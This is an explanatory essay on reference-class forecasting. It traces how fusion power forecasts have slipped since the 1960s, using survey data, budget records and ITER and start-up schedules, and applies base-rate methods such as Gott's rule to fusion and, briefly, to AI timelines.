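# Judging technology forecasts by the record of earlier ones: fusion power and AI timelines

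## What is being forecast, and how a reference class works

Fusion power is electricity made from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they merge. Physicists have worked toward it for more than sixty years, and no fusion plant has yet sent power to a grid. The long wait led to a joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, repeated it in June 2026 at a session of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series*. People give different numbers of years when they tell it, and nobody seems to know who told it first. A reporter looked for the origin for Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* and didn't find it.

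People use the joke to doubt the next fusion forecast, because experts have missed the dates they named before. They also use it to doubt forecasts about other technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). When somebody says that machines as capable as people are twenty years off, somebody else answers that fusion was too. In both cases, people treat past missed dates as evidence about a date that has not come yet. Whether this is good evidence depends on which event the forecasters meant and which past cases are similar enough to the new one to be informative.

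### What counts as fusion arriving

The reaction that interests engineers most joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium. The products weigh slightly less than the ingredients, and the missing mass appears as energy. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees, dense enough for collisions, and confined for long enough. Physicists use the product of temperature, density and confinement time, called the triple product, as a common measure of progress. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel, holds the plasma in magnetic fields. The main alternative is to crush a fuel pellet with lasers so fast that it burns before it flies apart.

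A forecast that fusion will "arrive" may mean any of these events, in rough order of difficulty:

- scientific gain above 1: the fuel releases more fusion energy than the machine delivered to it (physicists write this ratio as Q);
- net electricity: a whole plant generates more electricity than it draws;
- a demonstration plant: the first fusion plant to send power to a grid;
- a commercial plant: the first to sell that power competitively.

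Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has passed a scientific gain of 1. The laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) describes how a shot works. Amplifiers raise a weak pulse to about 4 megajoules (MJ) of infrared light in 192 beams, and optics convert this to about 2 MJ of ultraviolet. The beams enter a small metal can and heat it to more than 3 million degrees Celsius. X-rays from the can blast away the surface of a 2-millimetre capsule inside, driving the fuel inward until it fuses. In a good shot, helium nuclei from the first reactions heat the fuel around them and the burn spreads.

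Fusion ignition has two possible dates, depending on how it is defined. Judged by the conditions inside the plasma, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) reached it in August 2021. The National Academies define ignition as fusion yield above laser energy, which NIF first achieved on December 5, 2022 (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). That day the lasers delivered 2.05 MJ to the target and the fuel released 3.15 MJ, a gain of about 1.5 (Osolin, 2024). The record, set on April 7, 2025, is 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

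Scientific gain leaves out the electricity that the lasers consume. Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, puts it at more than 300 to 400 MJ for the December 2022 shot. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) has about 422 MJ. On these figures the shot gave back roughly 1 percent of what the lasers drew, and the record shot, if it drew about as much, 2 or 3 percent. For a power plant the relevant ratio is approximately

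electricity out ÷ electricity in = laser efficiency × Q × efficiency of turning heat into electricity.

Suppose the last term is 40 percent, a fair figure for a steam plant. NIF's lasers deliver only 0.5 to 0.7 percent of the electricity they use to the target as light, so with those lasers the ratio would reach 1 at a gain between 370 and 510. Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's institute for fusion technology, told the Council on Foreign Relations that a gain of about fifteen would be enough for a plant to power itself, with nothing left over for the grid. By the same formula, that would require lasers that are about 17 percent efficient. NIF's are much less efficient because its designers wanted data for the US nuclear weapons programme and did not aim at efficiency. A plant would therefore need far more efficient lasers as well as a rise in gain from above 4 to fifteen. Livermore also typically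 fires no more than one fusion experiment of this kind a month, Budil said, while a laser plant would need ten a second and about a million targets a day.

No magnetic machine has reached a gain of 1. The highest gain in a tokamak dates from 1997, at the Joint European Torus (JET) in England. JET later set records for total fusion energy in a single shot, with 59 MJ in 2021 and 69 MJ in 2023, at gains of 0.33 and 0.37.

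SPARC, a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is assembling in Massachusetts, is next in line if the company is right. The company predicts 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power and a gain above 10 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). Its first schedule had SPARC running in 2025 (MindLounge, *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant*, 2026). By January 2026 the company expected first plasma in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). That summer its chief executive said the machine was roughly 80 percent built and expected construction to end in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base. In late August Shankland, a writer for the company, wrote of starting operations "in coming months" (*Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). SPARC was still under construction on November 25 (MoveTheNeedle.news,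 *Fusion’s 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts*, 2026). First plasma is a low-power trial, and the attempt at a gain above 1 will come later. ITER, the much larger international tokamak in southern France, is scheduled to begin research operations in 2034 and to use deuterium–tritium fuel in 2039, but it will not generate electricity.

Nobody has reached net electricity either. In the summer of 2026, the Wisconsin start-up Realta Fusion lit bulbs with current taken straight from its machine. This was a first for a commercial firm, but the machine did not produce net power (Stan, 2026, *Realta Fusion powers a bulb straight from its reactor*).

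The dates given for fusion plants run from 2028 to the middle of the century. Helion Energy says it will supply Microsoft in 2028. Commonwealth Fusion plans to have ARC, a plant of about 400 megawatts in Virginia, on the grid in the early 2030s. TechSpot reports that Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, thinks a pilot plant that produces net electricity is achievable by the late 2030s. He expects such early plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around mid-century. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and start-ups that must show investors a route to revenue have a reason to name early dates. Some of it arises because the forecasts are for different events. Cowley's two dates are a decade or more apart because one is for a pilot plant and the other is for a commercial reactor. Getting from one to the other requires solving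 problems that a gain figure does not measure: making components that survive years of radiation, producing steady output instead of short bursts, and building a plant that breeds its own tritium, which researchers have done only in the laboratory.

### What counts as AI arriving

AI forecasts have the same problem, arguably to a greater degree. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but definitions differ, and no measurement comparable to fusion's ratio of energy out to energy in can settle whether it has been achieved. People who agree on what today's systems do can therefore still disagree on whether AGI already exists.

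Survey researchers have tried to define the event precisely. Katja Grace and colleagues, who have surveyed large numbers of AI researchers, ask about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, "every task" includes plumbing and nursing, and as of December 2026 AI has not reached that point. Narrower milestones combine one task with one standard, such as beating a top professional at the board game Go, which the program AlphaGo did in 2016, or folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant. AI systems have passed many of these milestones.

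Fusion's milestones build on one another, since a plant must produce net electricity before it can sell it, but the narrow AI milestones have no such order. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, decades before any could hold an open-ended conversation. So a forecaster's success or failure in predicting one narrow AI milestone is weaker evidence about AGI than it may look.

### The textbook committee

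Once the event is defined, there are two ways to estimate when it will happen. One is to study the case itself, including the remaining tasks, the people and the budget. The other, called the outside view, is to look at how similar cases turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the idea in the 1970s, and Kahneman liked to explain it with a story about a committee he sat on. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces the story as he told it in a 2023 interview.

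About fifty years earlier, Kahneman and a group at the Hebrew University were writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. The work was going well. He asked everyone to write down, independently, when they would hand a completed textbook to the Ministry of Education. All the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked a member who was an expert on curricula how similar groups had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven or eight years, and not many had taken more than ten. He rated their own group slightly below average.

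A few minutes earlier, the expert had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. He already knew the facts that contradicted it but had not seen them as relevant. The committee then made the same mistake, even though it now had those facts, and carried on. According to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the textbook took another eight years, and the ministry never used it.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford scholar of large projects whom Kahneman called the expert on the subject, turned the idea into a planning method, reference class forecasting, with three steps:

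1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it. Here it was other teams writing new curricula.
2. Find how outcomes were distributed in that class. The share of cases with a given outcome is its base rate: 40 percent for never finishing, and close to zero for finishing within two and a half years.
3. Place the new case within the distribution. A team slightly below average should expect a little worse than the base rate, so somewhat less than a 60 percent chance of ever finishing.

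The second step relied on one man's memory rather than a count. It still produced a far better forecast than the committee's detailed knowledge of its own project, because the gap between two years and eight was so large that even a rough estimate revealed it. When the gap is smaller, the quality of the data and the choice of class matter more. Choosing the class was easy here because it was, as Kahneman said, "pretty obvious". It is harder when forecasting a film's success, because one could use the director's other films or films of the same genre. Kahneman thought Flyvbjerg would advise using more than one class, and thinking harder if their results differ.

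### Forecasts, arrivals and trends

The curriculum expert reported how long other teams had taken, not how long they had expected to take. The joke about fusion is about what people expected, for a technology that has not yet arrived. People arguing about fusion and AI often mix up these two kinds of record, both with each other and with a third kind of evidence, the measured trend.

| Evidence | One entry for fusion | One entry for AI |
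|---|---|---|
| Record of forecasts | A panel in 1986 says 25 to 30 years | A survey respondent names a year for high-level machine intelligence |
| Record of arrivals | Years from first experiment to working plant for another energy source | Years from invention to wide use for an earlier general-purpose technology |
| Measured trend | The best scientific gain achieved by a given year | Computing power used to train the largest models in a given year |

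A measured trend is the most reliable of the three as a description of the past because it doesn't depend on anyone's optimism. NIF's best gain, for example, rose from 1.5 to 4.13 in 28 months. To predict a date from the trend, a forecaster has to assume that it will continue and that a certain level will be enough. For laser fusion, that level may be a gain of 15 or several hundred, depending on the lasers.

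The curriculum expert's answer was so useful because a record of how long earlier projects took to finish is direct evidence of how long a new one might take. Fusion power can add only an incomplete case to such a record, since it remains unfinished after more than sixty years of work. One incomplete case is a poor basis for a base rate, whether for AI or for fusion itself, so anyone who wants a reference class of completed technologies needs to choose others and defend the choice.

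The joke rests on a record of forecasts, which is primarily evidence about forecasters. Each entry has a year, a stated wait (the N in "N years away") and an implied date, which is the sum of the two. Gizmodo's reporter found two early entries, a recollection from the 1960s that put fusion 50 years away and the 1986 panel's forecast of 25 to 30 years. Both imply a date in the 2010s. The stated wait shrank between the two forecasts about as fast as the years passed, rather than staying at 30 as in the joke, and the implied date still passed without a fusion plant. Shutaro Takeda of Kyoto University, who reviewed 45 publications on the question, also finds that the wait has changed over time.

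A missed date does not always show that the forecaster misjudged the technology. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan argues that for much of the period governments funded fusion below the level at which it could succeed, and that budgets collapsed after oil prices fell in the late 1980s. Budil likewise describes the wait as depending on how much money is invested. Both run fusion research and would gain from larger budgets, which is a reason to check their claim against what forecasters wrote at the time. Some early dates may have been conditional forecasts, which hold only if something else happens, such as funding reaching a given level. To judge a missed date, we need to know whether the forecast had such a condition and whether it was met.

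## How far away fusion has been said to be since the 1960s

A single missed date may be due to bad luck or to a condition that nobody met. A run of forecasts over several decades is more informative because it shows how the date moved as physicists learned more. The stated wait and the implied date describe a single forecast. To describe a run, we also need the slope of the wait, which is how much the stated wait changes per calendar year. If physicists say in 1990 that fusion is 30 years away and in 2000 that it is 25 years away, the wait has fallen by five years in ten, a slope of −0.5, and the implied date has moved from 2020 to 2025. In general, the implied date moves by (1 + slope) years per calendar year.

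| Slope of the wait | Movement of the implied date | What "30 years" in 1990 has become by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Stands still | 20 years, still 2020 |
| 0 | Slips one year every year | 30 years, now 2030 |
| +1 | Slips two years every year | 40 years, now 2040 |

The joke implies that the slope is 0. We would hope for a slope of −1 from a good forecaster, but people can also produce one by repeating the same wrong date for decades. A slope is also meaningless unless the forecasts are about the same event, and fusion forecasters are often vague about whether they mean a demonstration plant or a commercial one.

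### Dated forecasts from 1968 to 1979

In February 1968 *Science News* carried a forecast by David Rose, a fusion researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Temming reprints in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. Rose thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. This would put fusion power on the grid in roughly 25 to 35 years, between 1993 and 2003. The magazine's headline was "Power within 30 years".

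Three years later Richard Post, who worked on magnetic confinement at Livermore, was far more hopeful. Post (1971), in *Fusion*, expected the first applications in the 1980s and fusion in full swing by 1990, a wait of under twenty years. A recent Soviet result gave him reason for hope. Through most of the 1960s plasma had leaked out of magnetic machines much faster than the simplest theory predicted, and the leak seemed to get worse as the plasma got hotter. Then Soviet physicists reported that their T-3 tokamak had held a plasma at about 10 million degrees for about 10 milliseconds, within a factor of three of the theoretical best. According to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from an American think tank, Western physicists doubted the measurement until a British team took its own laser thermometer to Moscow and confirmed it in 1969. Some of the difference between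 Rose and Post is probably a response to this good news, and some is temperament, as Post suggested when he described his predictions as "those of an optimist, but I hope not those of a fool".

He also set two conditions. Confinement physics had to progress as he predicted over the next five years, and research could not survive on "a static or declining budget". People who quote his dates tend to leave out both conditions, and the field's defenders tend to remember only the one about the budget.

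Not everyone in the US government was hopeful either. GAO (1979), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, advised legislators not to rely on fusion to solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems. That forecast was right, so people don't repeat it when they joke about fusion predictions.

### Forty-five publications, 1986 to 2022

A few famous predictions don't show what experts in general believed. Takeda, Keeley and Managi made the most systematic attempt to find out in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023). They searched three databases of scholarly literature for fusion terms together with phrases such as "years away" and "always years", followed up references, and screened the results by title, abstract and full text. They preferred peer-reviewed articles but also included reports, conference papers, editorials and news features. This left 45 publications.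 They used the midpoint when a publication gave a range, and inferred the kind of plant from context when it wasn't stated. Their table has 23 estimates of the wait for a demonstration plant and 26 for a commercial one, because some publications gave both.

They then fitted two kinds of line to each set. The straight lines slope downward by 0.25 years per year for a demonstration plant and 0.43 for a commercial plant. (One sentence of the article swaps the two figures, but the next sentence and the table give them correctly.) These slopes imply that the predicted date of a demonstration plant has slipped by about nine months a year, and that of a commercial plant by about seven. But neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no trend, scatter alone would produce a slope at least this large about 21 percent of the time for demonstration plants and 17 percent of the time for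 commercial plants. The lines account for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation.

Curves fit better. For demonstration plants Takeda and colleagues used a parabola, which accounts for about a third of the variation and peaks in 2006 at a wait of 29.2 years. For commercial plants they used a cubic, with a peak of 53 years in 2001. On their reading, scientists were optimistic in the 1980s, lost confidence in the 1990s and 2000s, and regained it after 2010. They report the parabola's value at ten-year intervals, and adding each wait to its year gives the implied dates:

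| Year | Fitted wait for a demonstration plant (years) | Implied date | Slope over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | +0.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | −0.05 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | −1.0 |

The three decades happen to come close to the three slopes in the first table. In the 1990s the implied date slipped by almost two years per year. In the 2000s it slipped by one year per year, as in the joke. Since 2012 it has stayed at about 2040. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the saying is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and their figures support this for the last decade but not for the whole thirty years. Between 1992 and 2022 the wait fell by a year and a half while the implied date slipped by more than 28 years, very nearly as the joke describes.

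The rise and fall in waits for a demonstration plant depends heavily on one remark. Only one of the 23 waits dates from before 2000, and it gives the parabola its low starting point. It comes from a 1989 Livermore report, in the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", and the past tense leaves it unclear whether the writer was making a forecast or recalling one. Without it, a straight line through the other 22 waits has a slope of −0.57 and becomes statistically significant. The commercial waits are better evidence for a rise because more of them are early. They cluster around 30 years between 1986 and 1991 and around 50 between 1996 and 2003.

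About a dozen of the entries only quote the joke. The earliest of all, a remark that commercial fusion "always" seems to be 25 or 30 years away, comes from a 1986 panel discussion at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and is more a complaint about forecasts than a forecast. The data also include a figure of 50 years from a 2011 book, although its author mentions that figure to dispel it. Search terms like "always years" were bound to find such passages. Takeda and colleagues knew this and kept them, arguing that writers who can choose between a 30-year, a 40-year and a 50-year version will pick the one that matches their mood.

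I would have expected that defence to fail, one might say, but the table gives it some support.

The number of years in the joke has changed over time. It is 25 or 30 in 1986, 50 in every version between 1996 and 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 in nearly every version since. That pattern is too orderly to be random, but it may come from writers copying whichever version was current. The entries are therefore at best an imprecise record of opinion and add little independent evidence.

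Other entries have the wrong year or the wrong event. One records a 2005 forecast of a demonstration plant in 20 years, citing Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. Dean was recounting the advice of a 1990 government panel, which had proposed 2025 as a target, so the entry should be a wait of 35 years, stated in 1990. Another entry, from 2020, gives 15 years for a demonstration plant but is based on a date for the first sustained fusion reaction, which is an easier milestone. One textbook has two entries, for its 2005 and 2012 editions. Both editions say that a plant could be putting electricity into the grid "within 30 years", so the slope for that book is 0.

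We also can't use the parabola to predict when fusion will arrive, because it summarises the middle of the data and has no meaning beyond the ends. Extended forward, it reaches a wait of zero around 2031, nine years before the 2040 arrival implied by its value for 2022, because a parabola keeps getting steeper. Extended backward, it reaches zero around 1981, when no fusion plant existed and nobody thought one did.

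Most of these forecasts are also too recent to judge right or wrong. If each range is taken at its midpoint, only nine of the 46 forecasts in the table had come due by the end of 2026, and three of those were lower limits, such as "at least 25 years", which have held. A committee under the physicist John Holdren wrote in 1989 that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later, and events have not yet contradicted that forecast.

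### The 1976 plan and the funding defence

The funding defence is the claim that the early dates depended on money that never came. Its main evidence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The planners, chaired by Dean, described five programmes, called Logics, instead of naming a single date. The programmes differed mainly in how much money the government would provide.

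| Programme | Demonstration plant | Stated wait in 1976 | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at a fixed level of effort | Perhaps never | None | No total given |
| Logic II: moderate expansion | 2005 | 29 years | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | 22 years | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | 1993 | 17 years | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 14 years | $20.1 billion |

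Logic II would have cost more in total than the faster Logic IV, because it would have meant paying scientists and laboratories for more years. In Logic III, the reference case, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), a large tokamak at Princeton, would start in 1981. An ignition experiment would follow in the 1980s, then an experimental reactor producing net electricity by the early 1990s, and finally the demonstration plant.

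The phrase "fusion never" comes from Logic I. The planners wrote that at this pace a practical fusion system "might never be built", and later writers dropped the "might". According to IFP, US funding has stayed below the "fusion never" level since its peak in the 1980s.

We can check the defence against the budgets themselves, which the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory lists in PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*. Converted to 1978 dollars with the laboratory's own price index, actual spending on magnetic fusion compares with two of the plans as follows, in millions:

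| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 280 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 166 |

In 1978 and 1979, Congress gave the programme slightly more than Logic II required. Funding then fell below that level. Between 1978 and 1998, the year the Logic III plant would have opened, magnetic fusion received about $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars, 30 percent of what Logic III called for.

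Politics explains much of the gap. In October 1980 President Carter signed an act that called for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, at a cost of $20 billion over twenty years. The Reagan administration took office three months later, and Dean writes that the government never carried out the act. Oil prices then fell by almost 70 percent in real terms between 1981 and 1986. The Department of Energy (1985) wrote in a new plan that fusion had become less urgent, and dropped the goal of a reactor by 2000. For the 1996 fiscal year Congress appropriated 40 percent less than the department had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. TFTR closed in 1997, and the United States never built any of its planned successors.

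MIT researchers defended fusion's record in Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions* (2012). They wrote that fusion was "about $80-billion away" in worldwide spending, rather than a certain number of years away. They acknowledged a few over-optimistic predictions in the 1950s but thought fusion's reputation was otherwise undeserved. They were working on a tokamak that the government proposed to close, and they asked readers to write to Congress. An anonymous plasma physicist goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), arguing that we lack fusion because "we, as a civilization, never decided that it was a priority". The reviewer notes that the United States spent twice as much on peanut subsidies in 2016 as on fusion research.

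The defence succeeds, up to a point, for the 1976 plan. Its date of 1998 depended on spending $15.5 billion, and the government spent less than a third of that, so the forecast did not fail. The 1990 panel's target of 2025 should not count as a miss either, because the panel assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, and in 1996 it was $244 million.

But a forecast whose condition was never met is untested, which is weaker than having been right. The defence also doesn't cover Rose's 1968 forecast, which had no funding condition as *Science News* printed it and came well after the decade to which the MIT researchers confine the over-optimism. Funding also depends on progress. Governments cut fusion partly because oil was cheap and partly because they had little to show for thirty years of spending. Forecasting when fusion will arrive, rather than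 when it could, therefore requires forecasting the budget as well as the physics. A planner in 1976 who thought Congress was unlikely to pay for two decades of Logic III would have named a much later date.

### What proved hard besides money

The 1976 planners thought fusion required more than money. They listed physics results and engineering results as separate variables, and warned that the projected date depended substantially on optimism about both. Even with Logic III funding, a decision in 1979 to wait for better data could have delayed the demonstration plant from 1998 to 2004.

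When Lyman Spitzer started Princeton's fusion programme in the early 1950s, he expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have what was essentially a prototype reactor running within a decade. That machine, the Model C, was meant to reach 100 million degrees, but IFP reports that it reached one million and held its plasma for about a thousandth of a second. Spitzer had treated a plasma as a collection of independent particles, but real plasmas were turbulent and leaked, so more money in 1955 would have paid for larger machines based on the same mistaken theory.

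TFTR is a fairer test of the 1976 plan because it was the only large step that Congress funded. It was due to start operating in mid-1981 and produced its first plasma in 1982, a small delay for such a machine. Its designers wanted it to reach a scientific gain of 1, but its gain was only about 0.3 when it set a record for fusion power in 1994. Its foreign rivals, JET and Japan's JT-60, also failed to reach 1 in the 1980s. Given this shortfall in performance, the next steps would probably have needed more time than the plan allowed, though how much more is unknown.

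The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a test of the defence in a programme whose budget was growing. Spending on inertial fusion, most of it for nuclear weapons research, rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999, and from 1996 it exceeded spending on magnetic fusion. NIF was due to be finished in 2002 for $2.1 billion. It opened in 2009 and cost about $4 billion, by IFP's account. That year one of its physicists, Siegfried Glenzer, predicted ignition within the year, according to Scientific American's *Why Nuclear Fusion Won’t Solve the Climate Crisis*. Two years later a senior official at the Department of Energy said that ignition was "proving more elusive than hoped". National Geographic's *Fusion* (2012) reported that NIF had still not achieved it in October 2012. Ignition came in 2021 or 2022, depending on the definition, so a predicted wait of less than a year became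 twelve or thirteen years, even though the facility was finished and funded.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) can be used to support either side of the argument. Its record shows that funding a project does not make its forecasts reliable. But NIF did eventually reach its goal, because the government kept funding it through a decade of failure, and no magnetic fusion programme in the United States had such sustained support.

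Takeda and colleagues' table lists Ed Moses, NIF's director, as saying in 2010 that a demonstration plant was 20 years away, which implies a date of 2030. The entry is only a fragment of a sentence, so he may have been repeating a common estimate. NIF's laser still fires far too rarely for a power plant.

### ITER's schedule

ITER has a published schedule, so its waits are easier to follow than those of the field as a whole:

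| Stated in | Milestone | Date given | Stated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Completion of the original design | 2008 | 11 years |
| 2006 | Smaller redesigned machine comes online | 2016 | 10 years |
| 2012 | End of construction | About 2022 | 10 years |
| 2022 | First experiments | 2025 | 3 years |
| 2026 | Research operations begin | 2034 | 8 years |

The slopes are rough because the milestones are not identical. The date for starting the machine slipped by 26 years in the 29 years from 1997 to 2026, a slope of about −0.1. The dates for full-power operation have slipped somewhat more slowly. In 2012 the MIT researchers expected a gain of 10 in 2028 or 2029, and deuterium–tritium fuel is now scheduled for 2039, a slip of about ten years in fourteen.

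Lack of money explains the early part of this record better than the late part. In the 1990s ITER's partners could not agree to pay for the first design. Japan asked for a three-year delay, the United States withdrew in 1998, and the remaining partners settled for a machine with a third of the power. Since construction began, ITER has slipped even as its official cost rose from an estimated $5 billion for the redesign to $22 billion. In 2022 the reviewer on Astral Codex Ten thought a new director had put the project back on track, citing six months as its longest delay since 2014. The date has since slipped by nine years.

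Many plans for a demonstration plant involve waiting for ITER's results, so a delay to ITER also delays any public programme that depends on it. The MIT researchers expected a demonstration plant around 2040 and profitable plants around 2050, assuming that ITER would be working by the late 2020s. Private companies have designed their plans not to depend on ITER.

### Private money and private dates

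If money was the obstacle, the last few years should look different from the decades before. The Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts private investment in fusion at $420 million for 2011 to 2015, $1.5 billion for 2016 to 2020, and $9.8 billion for 2021 to 2025. Companies estimate that they need over $77 billion more to reach the market. The MIT researchers' $80 billion estimate from 2012 was for one worldwide effort to reach a working plant, while the companies' total covers many rival designs, most of which will presumably fail. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that the remaining cost of fusion has stayed the same.

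Forecasts of the wait for fusion have shortened since the investment arrived. Takeda and colleagues note the coincidence but decline to say whether the companies caused the new confidence or benefited from it, because expectations had begun to improve before most of the companies existed. The dates that companies give investors are a different kind of evidence from remarks in journals, and only a few of those dates have passed.

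In 2022, Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to finish SPARC in 2025, and its current target is the first half of 2027. The completion date has slipped about two years in four, for a slope near −0.5, which is much better than ITER's. According to Fortune, first plasma is due in 2027 and the ARC power plant in the early 2030s, which gives the company three to six years between the two.

In 2023 Helion Energy, which Sam Altman of OpenAI backs, announced that it would switch on a fusion plant in five years. MIT Climate's *This startup says its first fusion plant is five years away* reported that several nuclear experts doubted it, mainly because Helion would not say whether its machines had ever released more energy than they consumed. Helion had earlier said its Polaris prototype would show net electricity in 2024. It did not, and nobody has reached that milestone since. The date for the plant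 is still 2028, so the predicted wait has shortened by one year each year, a slope of exactly −1, but an essential earlier step is at least two years late. A delay in an early milestone is often the first sign that a final date will move, so both are worth tracking.

Forecasters in this field rarely attach probabilities to dates, but the *Astral Codex Ten* reviewer did. The reviewer gave an 80 percent chance by 2035, and 90 percent by 2040, that somebody would either achieve a gain above 5, in steady operation or with one shot a second, or sell fusion power. For SPARC, the reviewer gave a 30 percent chance of success by 2025 and 70 percent by 2030. SPARC did not succeed by 2025, which the reviewer had thought the more likely outcome, so the result counts slightly in the reviewer's favour, whereas a flat prediction of success by 2025 would have been wrong.

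Forecasters who are not raising money for a fusion company are more cautious. Since December 2016 the forecasting site Metaculus has asked its users *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into service?* (2016). In July 2025 the median answer of 251 forecasters was November 2041, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2034 to 2055. In December 2024 the median had been October 2040 in one snapshot and December 2040 in another. The median therefore slipped by about a year, but seven months is too short to establish a trend, especially when two snapshots from the same month differ by eleven weeks.

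The width of the distribution matters more than its drift. These forecasters put a quarter of their probability before mid-2034 and another quarter after September 2055, so a start-up that delivers in the early 2030s and a public programme that takes until mid-century would both fit their forecast. Their median is also within two years of the 2040 implied by Takeda and colleagues' curve for 2022. That agreement offers only limited support for either estimate, because people who forecast fusion online have mostly read the same experts.

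## Turning "always N years away" into a probability

Forecasters on Metaculus can use everything they know about fusion, from magnets to budgets. Somebody who answers a new forecast with the joke that fusion is "always N years away" uses only the fact that people have expected a fusion plant for decades and there isn't one. To get a probability from that, we have to decide what the joke means, because it fits several precise claims that give quite different probabilities. The calculations below count the years from 1951, when the US government began funding fusion research, according to IFP, to the opening of a demonstration plant. As of 2026, the wait has lasted 75 years.

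### A constant chance each year

An atom of promethium-145, a radioactive metal, lasts about 25 years on average before it decays. The atom doesn't wear out, so its hazard rate (the chance that it decays in the next year, given that it hasn't yet) never changes. If it is still there after 25 years, or even after a century, physicists expect it to last another 25 on average. An honest forecaster would therefore give the same average wait every year until the atom decayed, and each forecast would be correct.

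If fusion behaved like this, with a median wait of N years, the chance of still waiting after t years would be 2^(−t/N). For a median of 30 years and a wait of 75, that is 2^(−2.5), or about 18 percent. Seventy-five years without a plant would be moderately bad luck, and "30 years away" would still be the correct forecast in 2026. The chance of a plant within the next ten years would be 21 percent.

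The result is sensitive to N, which is vague in the joke. The chance of waiting this long falls to 7 percent with a median of 20 years and rises to 35 percent with a median of 50. If "30 years" is the average wait and not the median, the chance is 8 percent, because a few very long waits pull the average up, so the median is below 30 years.

The comparison has two problems. Physicists know the hazard rate of promethium because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay, and nobody has watched many fusion programmes. Fusion forecasters have also mostly named dates, whereas physicists forecast a rate for the atom. If physicists had named a year for its decay and kept moving the date without changing their theory, we would doubt the theory.

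The other problem is that fusion's hazard rate can't have been constant. In 1951 nobody could confine a hot plasma, so the chance of a plant in 1952 was zero. If we count from 1969, when British physicists confirmed the Soviet tokamak result, the wait is 57 years, and the probability of waiting that long without a plant rises from 18 to 27 percent. Progress since then should have raised the rate further, although nobody knows by how much.

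### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, proposed a way to forecast without knowing the hazard rate. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) retells how Gott came to it. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that since there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, he had an even chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. If he was, the Wall would last for between a third of its age and three times its age, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down twenty years after his visit.

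Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, made this into a general rule. Suppose that we have waited t years and that today is a random moment in the whole wait. The share of the wait already behind us is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. We will wait more than s further years only if that share is below t/(t + s), so

chance of arrival within the next s years = s ÷ (t + s).

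For fusion, with t = 75, this gives a 12 percent chance within 10 years, 29 percent within 30, and 50 percent within 75. Gott usually quotes a 95 percent range, which here is about 2 to 2,925 years. AI research has had 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so the same formula gives a 12.5 percent chance of AGI within 10 years, if it has not arrived already. Elapsed time alone barely distinguishes the two technologies, so anyone who thinks one is much closer than the other must be using other evidence.

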